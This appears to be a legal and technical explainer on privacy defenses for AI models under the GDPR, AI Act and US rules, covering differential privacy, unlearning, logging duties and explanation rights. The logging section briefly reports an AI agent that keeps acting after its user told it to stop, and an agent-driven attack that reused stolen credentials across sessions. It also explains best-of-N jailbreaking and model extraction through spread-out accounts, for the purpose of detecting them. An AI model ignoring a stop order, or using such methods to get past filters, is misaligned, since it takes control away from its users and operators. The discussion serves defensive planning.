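On September 4, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same information can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. An EU agency had passed coded comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors to a consultancy. The Court held that the agency should have told the commenters that the consultancy would receive their comments, because the agency could identify them, even if the consultancy couldn't. IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from the Maltese data protection authority, lists the ruling among the reasons for the new guidelines.

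A customer who can only query a model might therefore treat it as anonymous, while the developer, who holds the parameters and the training records, could not. The EDPB limits this argument. A cloud host that runs a lender's model on the lender's behalf must judge from the lender's position whether the model is anonymous. A developer that is likely to pass the model to someone who can identify people must also treat it as personal data, so a company that publishes its parameters needs the strongest evidence that the model is anonymous.

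A law against re-identification can count as a barrier if people generally obey it, but the EDPB gives a contractual ban less weight. Such a ban can only add to technical measures, so a developer can't replace differential privacy with terms of service that forbid extraction attacks.

A model can also stop being anonymous. The EDPB expects AI agents to make attacks easier, and it recommends safety margins and periodic reassessment. If a company claimed anonymity on the assumption that the model's parameters would stay secret, a leak could turn the model into personal data and oblige the company to report a breach.

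An amendment could still change these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus. The governments of the member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They would keep the present definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) but let companies train AI on personal data when they have a "legitimate interest", subject to people's right to object (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Easier rules on training wouldn't make the finished model anonymous. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the present GDPR applies until Parliament and the governments agree.

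### What the status means for defenses

A model that is personal data can still be lawful, but its operator needs a legal basis, must respect the rights of the people in the training data, and must secure the model. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk and gives encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) as examples. It doesn't require either in every case, so the operator has two broad strategies.

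| | Make the model anonymous | Treat the model as personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Main defenses | Differential privacy, filtering of training data | Access controls, encryption, query limits, output filters |
| What the company must show | That leaks are insignificant for every person | A legal basis and security that fits the risk |
| Erasure requests | Concern the training records | Can also concern the model |
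| Main drawback | Lower accuracy, and anonymity may expire | GDPR duties last as long as the model does |

A company that wants to call its model anonymous can't rely on output filters alone. The EDPB notes that these filters may make it harder to obtain data through queries but not protect the model from someone with direct access to it. Query limits have the same weakness, since a thief with a copy of the parameters can ignore them.

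Anonymity is especially valuable to developers who sell models. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect later use of the model. If the model still contains personal data, a buyer has to make an appropriate check of whether the developer obtained and used the data lawfully. Differential privacy can therefore make a model easier to sell as well as safer, but it has to be strong enough to support the claim that the model is anonymous.

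### What epsilon buys

A simple calculation shows how differential privacy limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Ana's record was in a lender's training data. Let D be the data with Ana's record and D′ the same data without it. The attacker examines the model that the training procedure M produces and answers "yes" if the model falls in some set O.

If Ana's record was there, the probability of a "yes" is the attack's true positive rate (TPR), or Pr[M(D) ∈ O]. If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR), or Pr[M(D′) ∈ O]. Putting both into the definition of differential privacy gives

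$$\mathrm{TPR}\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$$

This holds for every attack, however much computing power the attacker has and whatever they know about the other borrowers. The definition also covers "no" answers, and it still holds if D and D′ change places. Applying it that way gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε(1 − TPR) + δ, which rearranges to a second limit:

$$\mathrm{TPR}\ \le\ 1-e^{-\varepsilon}\,(1-\mathrm{FPR}-\delta)$$

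The table shows the lower of the two limits for an attacker who mistakes 1% of people outside the training data for people in it, assuming δ is small enough to ignore.

| Epsilon | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

Someone who ignored the model and said "yes" at random 1 percent of the time would also find 1 percent of the borrowers. With an epsilon of 1, the best attacker can do less than three times as well. An epsilon of 8 gives no useful cap, because the first formula's limit on the true positive rate is 2,981 percent and the second formula rules out almost nothing.

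Suppose the attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are borrowers, and wrongly names 90 of the others as borrowers. With an epsilon of 1, the attacker can correctly name at most about 27 borrowers, so at most 23 percent of the accusations are right. With an epsilon of 8, the limit rises to practically all 1,000 borrowers, which would make 92 percent of the accusations right.

The EDPB treats an attack as effective only if it gives the attacker enough confidence to single someone out. In one of its examples, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell which of many guesses is right, so the attack isn't considered effective. A 23 percent success rate may also fall short of that confidence, although it is more than double the 10 percent expected from blind guessing. An authority might still object if being in the data revealed that someone had a disease. The cap also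 fits the EDPB's demand that the risk be insignificant for everyone, because it applies to each person separately.

At an epsilon of 8, real attacks may still perform poorly, but the differential privacy guarantee no longer rules out an effective one. The company therefore has to rely on attack tests.

A low advertised epsilon can also mislead. The EDPB uses "record" for everything known to relate to one individual, while an engineer may calculate epsilon for one row of a dataset. If a customer has five loans in five rows, an epsilon of 1 per row becomes an epsilon of 5 for the customer, and the cap in the table rises from 2.7 percent to 99.3 percent.

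Repeated training also weakens the guarantee. If twelve monthly models are trained on the same people, each with an epsilon of 1, the epsilons add up to as much as 12, although more careful accounting gives a lower total. The guarantee is also weak if δ is too large. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, so with a million records and a δ of 0.00001 it would expose about ten people. Engineers therefore set δ well below one divided by the number of people.

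The noise also reduces accuracy, often most for small groups, which can create a problem under discrimination law.

### Who decides what epsilon is low enough

No data protection authority appears to have set a maximum epsilon for differential privacy. The EDPB names differential privacy as an example of an effective technique, but its standard is that the likelihood of identification must be "insignificant", and it does not define that word numerically.

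The main US guidance is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2025 as Special Publication 800-226. It helps organizations assess claims about differential privacy and doesn't set a maximum epsilon. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible, and says that the lack of standards makes it harder for organizations to use differential privacy well.

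A single legal maximum for epsilon would be hard to justify, because the same value can allow very different leaks in practice depending on the model and the data. It is better for a company to decide how much attack success it will tolerate and use the formula to calculate epsilon. If it decides that an attacker with a 1 percent false positive rate should find at most 5 percent of the people in the data, it needs an epsilon of at most ln(5), or about 1.6. An authority can challenge the 5 percent more easily than the epsilon, because the 5 percent is a judgment about harm. The company should also record δ, the number of releases and whether the guarantee covers people or rows.

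### Erasure requests

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand that a company erase their data in certain cases, such as after they withdraw consent. The company must act without undue delay and normally respond within a month, though it can take two more months for complex requests. It can refuse in some cases, for example when another law requires it to keep the data.

A company can easily delete a person's row from a database, but it may also have to change a model trained on that row if the model isn't anonymous. An anonymous model contains nothing about the person to erase. Strong differential privacy supports the argument that a model is anonymous, because training without the person's data would have produced almost the same model. If the model does contain the person's data, the company can retrain it without that data, try to make it unlearn the data, or filter its outputs.

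Retraining without the person's record is the surest way to comply, provided that the company also destroys the old model and its backups, but it can be extremely expensive for a large model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposed a design that reduces the expense. For example, a company could split its data into 20 parts, train a small model on each, and combine the models' answers, so that a single request would require retraining only one model. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate, since 20 requests from randomly placed people would affect about 13 of the 20 models. The small models may also be less accurate than one model trained on all the data.

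Even if a company retrains its model perfectly to remove a person's record, the change can reveal who asked for the deletion. Chen, Zhang and colleagues showed in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2021) that an attacker who can query both the old and the new model can work out whose record was removed by comparing their answers. Handling requests in batches makes this harder, but the company can't wait indefinitely for a batch to fill.

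In approximate unlearning, engineers adjust the existing parameters to cancel the record's influence. This takes far less computation, but it is hard to prove that it worked. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that, after unlearning with methods designed to preserve their other abilities, language models kept on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After the researchers compressed the parameters to four bits each, a common way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 percent. The adjustments had been so small that rounding removed many of them. These tests mainly used books and news articles, so the figures may differ for personal records.

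Better evidence of removal is available for some simple models. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2020), Guo, Goldstein and colleagues developed a removal method for models such as logistic regression. Its guarantee, much like that of differential privacy, limits how far the adjusted model can differ from one trained without the removed record. A lender that scores applicants with logistic regression could offer an authority this kind of proof, while the operator of a large chatbot would have to rely on experiments.

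An output filter is the fastest measure because a company can block answers about a person the same day. But the data stay in the parameters, and the filter needs a list of people to block, which is also personal data. A filter alone therefore probably doesn't satisfy Article 17 of the GDPR when the model contains the person's data, but it makes sense as a stopgap until the next retraining.

Lawmakers have considered accepting something close to a filter for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The Council of the EU's February draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would have required companies that had tried to avoid such data to remove any they found in a model. If removal meant re-engineering the model, they could instead have kept the data from influencing outputs or reaching third parties. The draft would have created an exception to the GDPR's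 ban on processing sensitive data but would not have changed Article 17. Negotiators have since replaced the draft, though White reports that the October position also includes safeguards for sensitive data in AI training.

Retraining could satisfy Article 17 in most cases. Approximate unlearning could do so if the company shows that nobody is reasonably likely to recover the person's data. No court has settled how much proof that takes, so a cautious company would compare the unlearned model with a retrained one under strong attacks.

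### Encrypted computation and validated cryptography

Encryption limits who can read data, but it doesn't make the data anonymous. The European Data Protection Board accepts that encryption can support anonymisation, but warns that it is meant to be reversible, so a company must ask whether someone could obtain the key or break the cipher.

Homomorphic encryption and secure enclaves extend the protection of encryption to data being processed. With homomorphic encryption, a server calculates on encrypted inputs and returns an encrypted answer that only the key holder can read. A secure enclave decrypts data inside a protected area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. Either technique can count toward the security that Article 32 of the GDPR requires.

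US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive unclassified information must use modules validated under the FIPS 140-3 standard, and many of their contractors must do the same. A module is the hardware or software that does the encrypting. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and a program run by NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issues the certificate.

A module can be validated only for algorithms that NIST has approved, such as the widely used cipher AES. The usual homomorphic schemes, including BFV and CKKS, have not been approved, though NIST has been studying such schemes and the list may have changed. Under NIST's policy, data protected only by unvalidated cryptography count as unencrypted, and this includes data protected only by an unapproved homomorphic scheme.

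Federal rules remove much of the benefit of homomorphic encryption for an agency. Suppose a tax agency wants a cloud company to score encrypted tax records without being able to read them. The rules treat those records as readable, so the company needs authorization to hold them. The agency can still add homomorphic encryption as an extra layer, but it makes computation very slow and doesn't count toward compliance with FIPS 140-3.

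Secure enclaves fit the rules more easily because they can use approved algorithms, but using an approved algorithm doesn't make a product validated. An agency has to check whether a certificate covers the processor's own memory encryption or only a software library running inside the enclave, and whether the library's certificate lists that environment. NIST had also scheduled certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 to move to a historical list in September 2026, and agencies are not supposed to rely on that list for new systems.

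A private bank with no federal contracts has no such duty, so it can use a homomorphic scheme that a federal contractor can't count as protection.

### When a defense against evasion weakens privacy

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Song, Shokri and Mittal showed that adversarial training can help membership inference. They trained image classifiers with six defenses against evasion and measured the attacker's advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The advantage was up to 4.5 times as large against defended models as against undefended ones.

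Training on perturbed copies of a record can make it easier for an attacker to tell that the record was in the training data, probably because the record then has more influence on the model. The trained model is often much more robust to changes in its training images than to changes in new ones. An attacker can exploit this by altering a record slightly and checking whether the model stays confident.

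A later paper, *Trade-offs between Membership Privacy and Adversarially Robust Learning* (Hayes, 2020), found that robust models overfit less than ordinary ones in some settings and more in others, depending largely on the amount of training data. A provider therefore shouldn't assume that robustness always reduces privacy, or that its own model is a case where it doesn't.

The measure that Song and colleagues used is also weak evidence of whether a model meets the legal test. An advantage of 10 percentage points could mean that an attack flags 55 percent of members and 45 percent of other people, in which case the attacker learns very little about anyone. It could also mean that the attack flags 10.01 percent of members and 0.01 percent of other people. The attacker can then be nearly certain about the people flagged, if members are common enough in the group tested. For this reason, Carlini,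 Chien and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022) that researchers should report success at very low false positive rates. The EDPB's standard requires the same kind of test because it protects every individual.

A lender that adds adversarial training to meet a security duty should therefore repeat its privacy tests, because its earlier evidence of anonymity came from a different model. If the new model leaks more, the lender could collect more data, train against smaller changes to the input, or add differential privacy. Differential privacy's guarantee still holds if the training procedure limits each person's total contribution, including altered copies of their data, and adds enough noise. But the hypothetical lender can't combine adversarial training with differential privacy without exceeding its error limit.

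The lender could instead keep the robust model and accept that it is personal data. The lender would then have to handle erasure requests that apply to the model itself, and would still have to address membership inference under Article 15 of the AI Act.

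## Duties to keep records and duties to delete them

Many attacks can be detected only from a record of earlier queries, and the EU AI Act will require some logging for high-risk systems. But these records can contain personal or confidential material, so privacy laws and contracts push companies to delete them. A company can therefore be subject to both duties for the same log.

### Attacks that no single query reveals

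A classifier that checks one prompt at a time needs no record of earlier prompts, and it can discard each prompt after blocking it or letting it through. It can stop an attack that fits in one message, such as a plain request for malware.

Some attacks are split into parts that each look harmless, and others succeed through repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker makes small changes to a prompt, often hundreds of times, until one version gets through. Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of these versions and its mistakes are independent. An attacker who sends 300 versions has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. A count of blocked prompts would expose this attacker early, but a filter that keeps no record of earlier prompts cannot make that count.

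Larger operations spread the work across sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an attack on roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives an example without an attacker, in which an AI agent keeps acting after its user has told it to stop.

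After an attack, staff can also use stored queries to work out what the attacker obtained and to check whether a new filter would have stopped the attack.

### An attack spread over 1,000 accounts

Suppose a company sells access to a fraud model that labels transactions "accept" or "reject". The company has 100,000 honest accounts, and each sends two queries a day. An attacker who wants to copy the model opens another 1,000 accounts and uses them to send 100,000 queries over 50 days, also two per account per day. A limit on queries per account that stopped the attacker would also stop ordinary customers.

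The attacker does leave one trace, a high share of queries near the model's cutoff, because those queries reveal the most about where the cutoff lies. Suppose that 20 percent of the attacker's queries fall there, compared with 2 percent of honest users' queries.

If the company stores nothing, it sees about 4,400 near-cutoff queries a day and can't tell which 400 come from the attacker. If it refused them all, it would turn away ten honest queries for each one from the attacker.

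Now suppose the company keeps no queries but counts how many near-cutoff queries each account has sent in the past 30 days. An account sends 60 queries in that time, so an honest one should have about 1 near the cutoff and a hostile one about 12. The company flags any account with at least 8. If p is the share of an account's queries that fall near the cutoff, the probability of a flag is

$$\Pr[X\ge 8]=\sum_{k=8}^{60}\binom{60}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{60-k}$$

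This is 93.3 percent for a hostile account and 0.0026 percent for an honest one.

| What the company keeps | What it can see after 30 days | Accounts it can flag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Single queries with no link between them | None |
| Total queries per account | 1,000 new accounts with normal traffic | None |
| Near-cutoff queries per account | Unusually high counts | About 933 hostile, 3 honest |
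| Full logs for 30 days | The content of 60,000 hostile queries | The same accounts, and perhaps the other 67 |

Staff might find the remaining accounts by searching full logs for features that the hostile queries share, such as transactions built from the same template. Full logs also let the company test new ideas on past queries, whereas a counter helps only if somebody decided before the attack to count the right thing. Even with full logs, the attacker in this example has already collected 60 percent of the answers by day 30.

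### Duties to keep records

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Like the other high-risk duties, these will apply to uses such as credit scoring from December 2, 2027.

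The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a wanted person's face. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match. A credit model's log could plausibly hold just the time, the model version, an application number and the score, if that is enough to monitor the system.

The invented lender's contract lets it keep query data for at most 30 days. If each log entry contained the full application, the lender would have to keep it for six months under the Act and delete it after 30 days under the contract. No combination of defenses could satisfy both duties, and the Act's exception covers other laws but not private contracts. The lender could renegotiate the contract. It could also delete the application data after 30 days and keep the bare events for six months, provided that the contract's definition of "query data"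 doesn't include those events. But if it then discovered an attack on day 60, it could examine only times and scores, because the inputs would have been deleted.

Sector rules can require much more. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. An AI vendor's promise to delete the data doesn't relieve the lender of this duty. These records can help the lender investigate applicants who altered their data to get a better score, but not someone who probes the model without creating an application, for example by using a stolen password for the scoring service.

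### Duties to delete them

Article 5 of the GDPR, by contrast, restricts keeping personal data through two principles. Data minimisation limits the data to what is necessary for the purpose. Storage limitation forbids keeping it in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires. Neither principle specifies a retention period, so the company must choose one and be able to justify it.

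Under a recital of the GDPR, processing data is a legitimate interest when it is strictly necessary for network and information security. In *Breyer v Germany* (2016), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a website operator may have a legitimate interest in storing visitors' data after a visit to keep its site working. The company must still weigh that interest against the interests of the people in the log. It needs more than a legitimate interest to process sensitive data, such as the symptoms people describe to a chatbot.

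Data minimisation also requires considering whether less data would serve the same purpose. The fraud-model company would have trouble justifying full logs solely as a way to find hostile accounts, since its counters find 93 percent of them. It would have a better case if it could show that it regularly investigates attacks its counters miss.

The AI Act's logging duty gives a company a legal basis only for the records that the Act requires. A provider that also logs full prompts for security reasons has to justify that separately. In 2021 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended keeping ordinary security logs for six months to a year. That fits the Act's six-month minimum, but the CNIL was concerned mainly with records of who did what in a computer system, which usually reveal far less than stored conversations.

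### When monitoring counts as interception

Laws on wiretapping and the secrecy of communications can restrict monitoring even if a company deletes the data immediately. The US Wiretap Act generally forbids intercepting the contents of electronic communications, but it allows interception by a party to the communication or with one party's consent. A company that reads messages sent to its own chatbot usually counts as a party.

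California's stricter wiretap law generally requires everyone's consent and lets people sue for $5,000 per violation. An outside firm that a company hires to monitor conversations may therefore be sued for eavesdropping. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued Google, whose AI software processed the calls. In February 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so. Other judges have instead asked whether the vendor actually used the data.

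The capability test discourages monitoring vendors from combining customers' data to detect attacks. A vendor that serves 500 companies could spot an attacker who tries each of them once, but only if it can combine their data. That ability could make the vendor look like a third party with purposes of its own. Clear notice and consent reduce this risk. A contract that bars the vendor from combining customers' data also reduces it, but the vendor then can't see the wider attack.

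In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages on public communications services, including email and messaging apps. Others may not intercept or store these messages without the consent of the users concerned, unless a law authorises it. A person's conversation with a chatbot probably falls outside this rule, which concerns exchanges between people. But an AI assistant that reads incoming email reads messages from senders who never agreed to it. EU data protection authorities concluded in 2006 that email providers could scan for viruses as part of their duty to keep the service secure. The same reasoning seems to cover scanning for prompt injection, but keeping every scanned message for later analysis would be much harder to defend.

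### What AI providers keep

Many business customers want stricter terms than the law requires. Some have promised their own clients confidentiality. Microsoft has offered modified monitoring on its Azure OpenAI service to customers who "don't have the right to permit" storage and human review of their prompts. Under zero data retention, the provider can still screen each request as it arrives, but it keeps no history of past requests.

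By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to prevent harm. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention as a condition of using its strongest models, which it calls Covered Models. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, these now include versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something. A tamper-proof log records each access.

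Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found Anthropic's requirement to keep data logs difficult to accept. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this rule with OpenAI's plan to monitor for patterns of misuse while preserving zero retention. On September 1, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system similar to OpenAI's. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. The system entered public beta in November.

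| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Zero retention for the strongest models | Through customer-held storage, or with Anthropic's express authorization | With approval, which OpenAI can withdraw for specific models and customers |
| Content it may keep anyway | Flagged chats and sessions, for up to two years; data it must keep by law | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Examples of features outside zero retention | Batch processing, file storage, code execution | Batch processing, file storage, fine-tuning |

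OpenAI must notify a customer in writing if it makes a model ineligible for zero retention for that customer. It may then keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that its staff don't read unless the law requires them to. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff review that content.

A customer should read the exceptions as carefully as the main promise. A false alarm could leave a confidential conversation in Anthropic's storage for two years. Anthropic states this exception for zero-retention arrangements in general, so a customer that holds its own logs should confirm in its contract whether the exception still applies. Anthropic also warns customers not to rely on its systems to block the excluded features, so a programmer who uploads a file through one of them can place it outside the arrangement without noticing.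 The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that zero retention never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans (Free, Plus, Go and Pro).

### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can quickly override a company's deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and the newspaper later argued that OpenAI was deleting conversations that might show ChatGPT reproducing its articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

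The order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without zero data retention. (An API lets a customer's software query the model directly.) According to OpenAI, it didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. The last group was unaffected because OpenAI had no stored logs of their conversations.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The order also made it difficult for OpenAI to handle erasure requests from European users. Under the GDPR, a company can refuse to erase data that EU or member state law requires it to keep, but a US court order doesn't fit that exception. OpenAI would probably have had to rely on the exception for data needed in legal claims.

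The two sides then agreed to end the general duty, and Judge Wang approved the agreement on October 9, 2025. OpenAI could resume normal deletion for conversations after September 26. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order and continue preserving data from certain accounts the Times had identified.

After the order ended, the court could still make OpenAI hand over stored conversations. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered the company to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. A company that keeps 30 days of prompts for security should therefore assume that a court may make it keep them longer or hand them over. Its privacy notice should not promise deletion without mentioning that legal duties may prevent it.

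### Designs that keep less

The simplest compromise is to delete full logs sooner. In the fraud-model example, seven days of logs would contain only 14 queries from each account. If the company flagged accounts with at least five queries near the cutoff, it would find about 130 of the 1,000 hostile accounts in any given week and wrongly flag fewer than one honest account on average. Repeating the check for all seven weeks of the attack would find about 620, compared with 933 from a single check of a 30-day log. A patient attacker could also exploit short retention by sending queries more slowly.

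Pseudonymous counters store a code in place of the customer's name and a few numbers in place of the queries. They can cover a longer period with less intrusion on privacy, but the GDPR still treats them as personal data if the company can link the code back to the customer. The counters also miss any pattern that nobody chose to count. A company can also store a hash of each prompt, a short code computed from its text, to detect when two accounts send the same prompt. Changing one letter produces a different hash, so the slightly varied prompts in a best-of-N attack would look unrelated. Adding noise to service-wide totals, as differential privacy does, protects individuals further but leaves the company unable to tell which account to ban.

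A zero-retention contract may permit such counters, depending on how it defines the data. Anthropic, for example, briefly keeps hashes and estimates of prompt length for one feature but still counts the feature as eligible for zero retention because the feature stores no prompts or outputs. By contrast, OpenAI's description of its ordinary abuse logs lists prompts separately from the classifier results derived from them. A customer that wants neither kept should check that the contract covers both.

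With customer-held logs, conversations stay in storage the customer controls, and the provider's automated system analyses them there or reads them temporarily. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, examines a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. It sends alerts to the customer's security team, and Pogorelec reports that the alerts contain no prompts or responses. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, gives the customer the full alert. OpenAI learns only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account.

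The two versions handle a dishonest customer differently. An alert sent only to the customer's security team lets that team investigate an employee's misuse with the full logs, but it won't stop misuse that the team has approved. OpenAI's signal gives the provider a reason to act in that case, although the provider may have to judge a disputed alert without seeing the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it on appeal.

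Customer-held logs can also split up the evidence. If the attacker used stolen credentials from 1,000 companies, each company's storage would hold only 100 of the queries. The provider could connect them only if its system moved information between customers' storage, the kind of sharing that customers chose this design to avoid. Newly opened accounts are less of a problem because providers reserve these arrangements for approved or eligible customers, so an attacker who signs up with a credit card gets the standard terms.

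The customer also pays for the storage, manages the encryption keys and must apply its own deletion schedule, since the logs contain the same personal data wherever they are stored. A company that doesn't qualify for either system can still do some of this itself. Anthropic advises customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock to keep prompts and outputs in their own private storage for evaluation, and suggests that they set up human review of flagged prompts.

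On-device checks run a small classifier on the user's phone or laptop. They can stop a harmful prompt before it leaves the device, and the company doesn't need a central store of prompts to run them. In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive may require consent if the check reads information on the device and isn't strictly necessary for the service the user requested. Each check covers only one device, so it can't link activity across 1,000 accounts. An attacker who controls the device can also disable the check or query the model from another program.

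## Duties to explain decisions, and what explanations give to attackers

A company can keep its logs private unless a court or regulator asks for them, but it has to give explanations to outsiders. The recipient is usually an applicant who wants to know why a lender rejected them. It could also be someone trying to copy the model or find out whose data it was trained on, and the company often can't tell which. The risk depends mostly on the form of the explanation. A letter listing four reasons reveals very little to an attacker, while software that explains every query on request can reveal enough to reconstruct the whole model.

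### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B require a lender to give specific reasons when it refuses credit, closes an account or worsens an account's terms. The lender must send an adverse action notice that either includes the reasons or explains how to get them. It normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. Vague reasons, such as that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, do not satisfy Regulation B.

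The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on it. Four points in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* affect the choice of defenses:

- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car.
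- More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so in practice lenders stop at four.
- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted. "Length of residence" is enough.

The last point is the most useful to a lender worried that its model will be copied. Suppose a lender approves applicants when 3 × income − 4 × debt is at least 100, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30 scores 0. The commentary's suggested method is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed. If those applicants average an income of 50 and a debt of 12.5, this applicant falls 30 points short on income (120 against 150) and 70 points short on debt (−120 against −50). The notice would name debt and income but would not reveal the weights or the cutoff.

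Two CFPB circulars once applied these rules to machine learning. Under *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a lender could not use an algorithm if its complexity prevented the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons for a decision. A lender that used a separate method to explain its model afterwards had to be able to check that method's accuracy. Circular 2023-03 covered the sample forms that list common reasons.

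Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both in a Federal Register (2025) notice dated May 12, 2025, which describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, counts 67 withdrawn documents and points out that the CFPB didn't question their content in the notice.

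The duties that the withdrawn circulars interpreted remain in the statute, the regulation and the commentary. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns adverse action notices. The CFPB has also said that it is reducing its enforcement, so a lender with an unexplainable model may have less to fear from it, but other regulators and private plaintiffs can still rely on the same text.

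### Explanation rights in the European Union

The GDPR applies to more than credit decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 15(1)(h), that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this gave people a right to an explanation.

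The Court of Justice settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave the woman for each factor, and a list of scores it had produced over the surrounding year.

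The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The company must describe the process so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the real assessment differed from the one the company had shown her, the company must explain how it reached the real one.

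The Court added that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call such a statement, for example "With an income of €52,000 and a debt of €14,000, you would have been approved", a counterfactual explanation. This is probably the easiest kind of explanation to understand, but it can also be among the most revealing.

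Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a further right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a system in one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, other than critical infrastructure, and must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it also applies when a human makes the final decision. It doesn't apply where EU law already provides such a right.

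The start date of Article 86 is uncertain. The article is outside the postponed chapter on high-risk systems, so its original date of August 2, 2026 appears to have passed. But it depends on that chapter, which doesn't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no "high-risk system" to explain before then, though preparing one explanation that satisfies both laws would take little extra work.

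### When a company may hold something back

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its scoring method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice accepted that trade secrets deserve protection, but held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal one must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that Austria could not have a general rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

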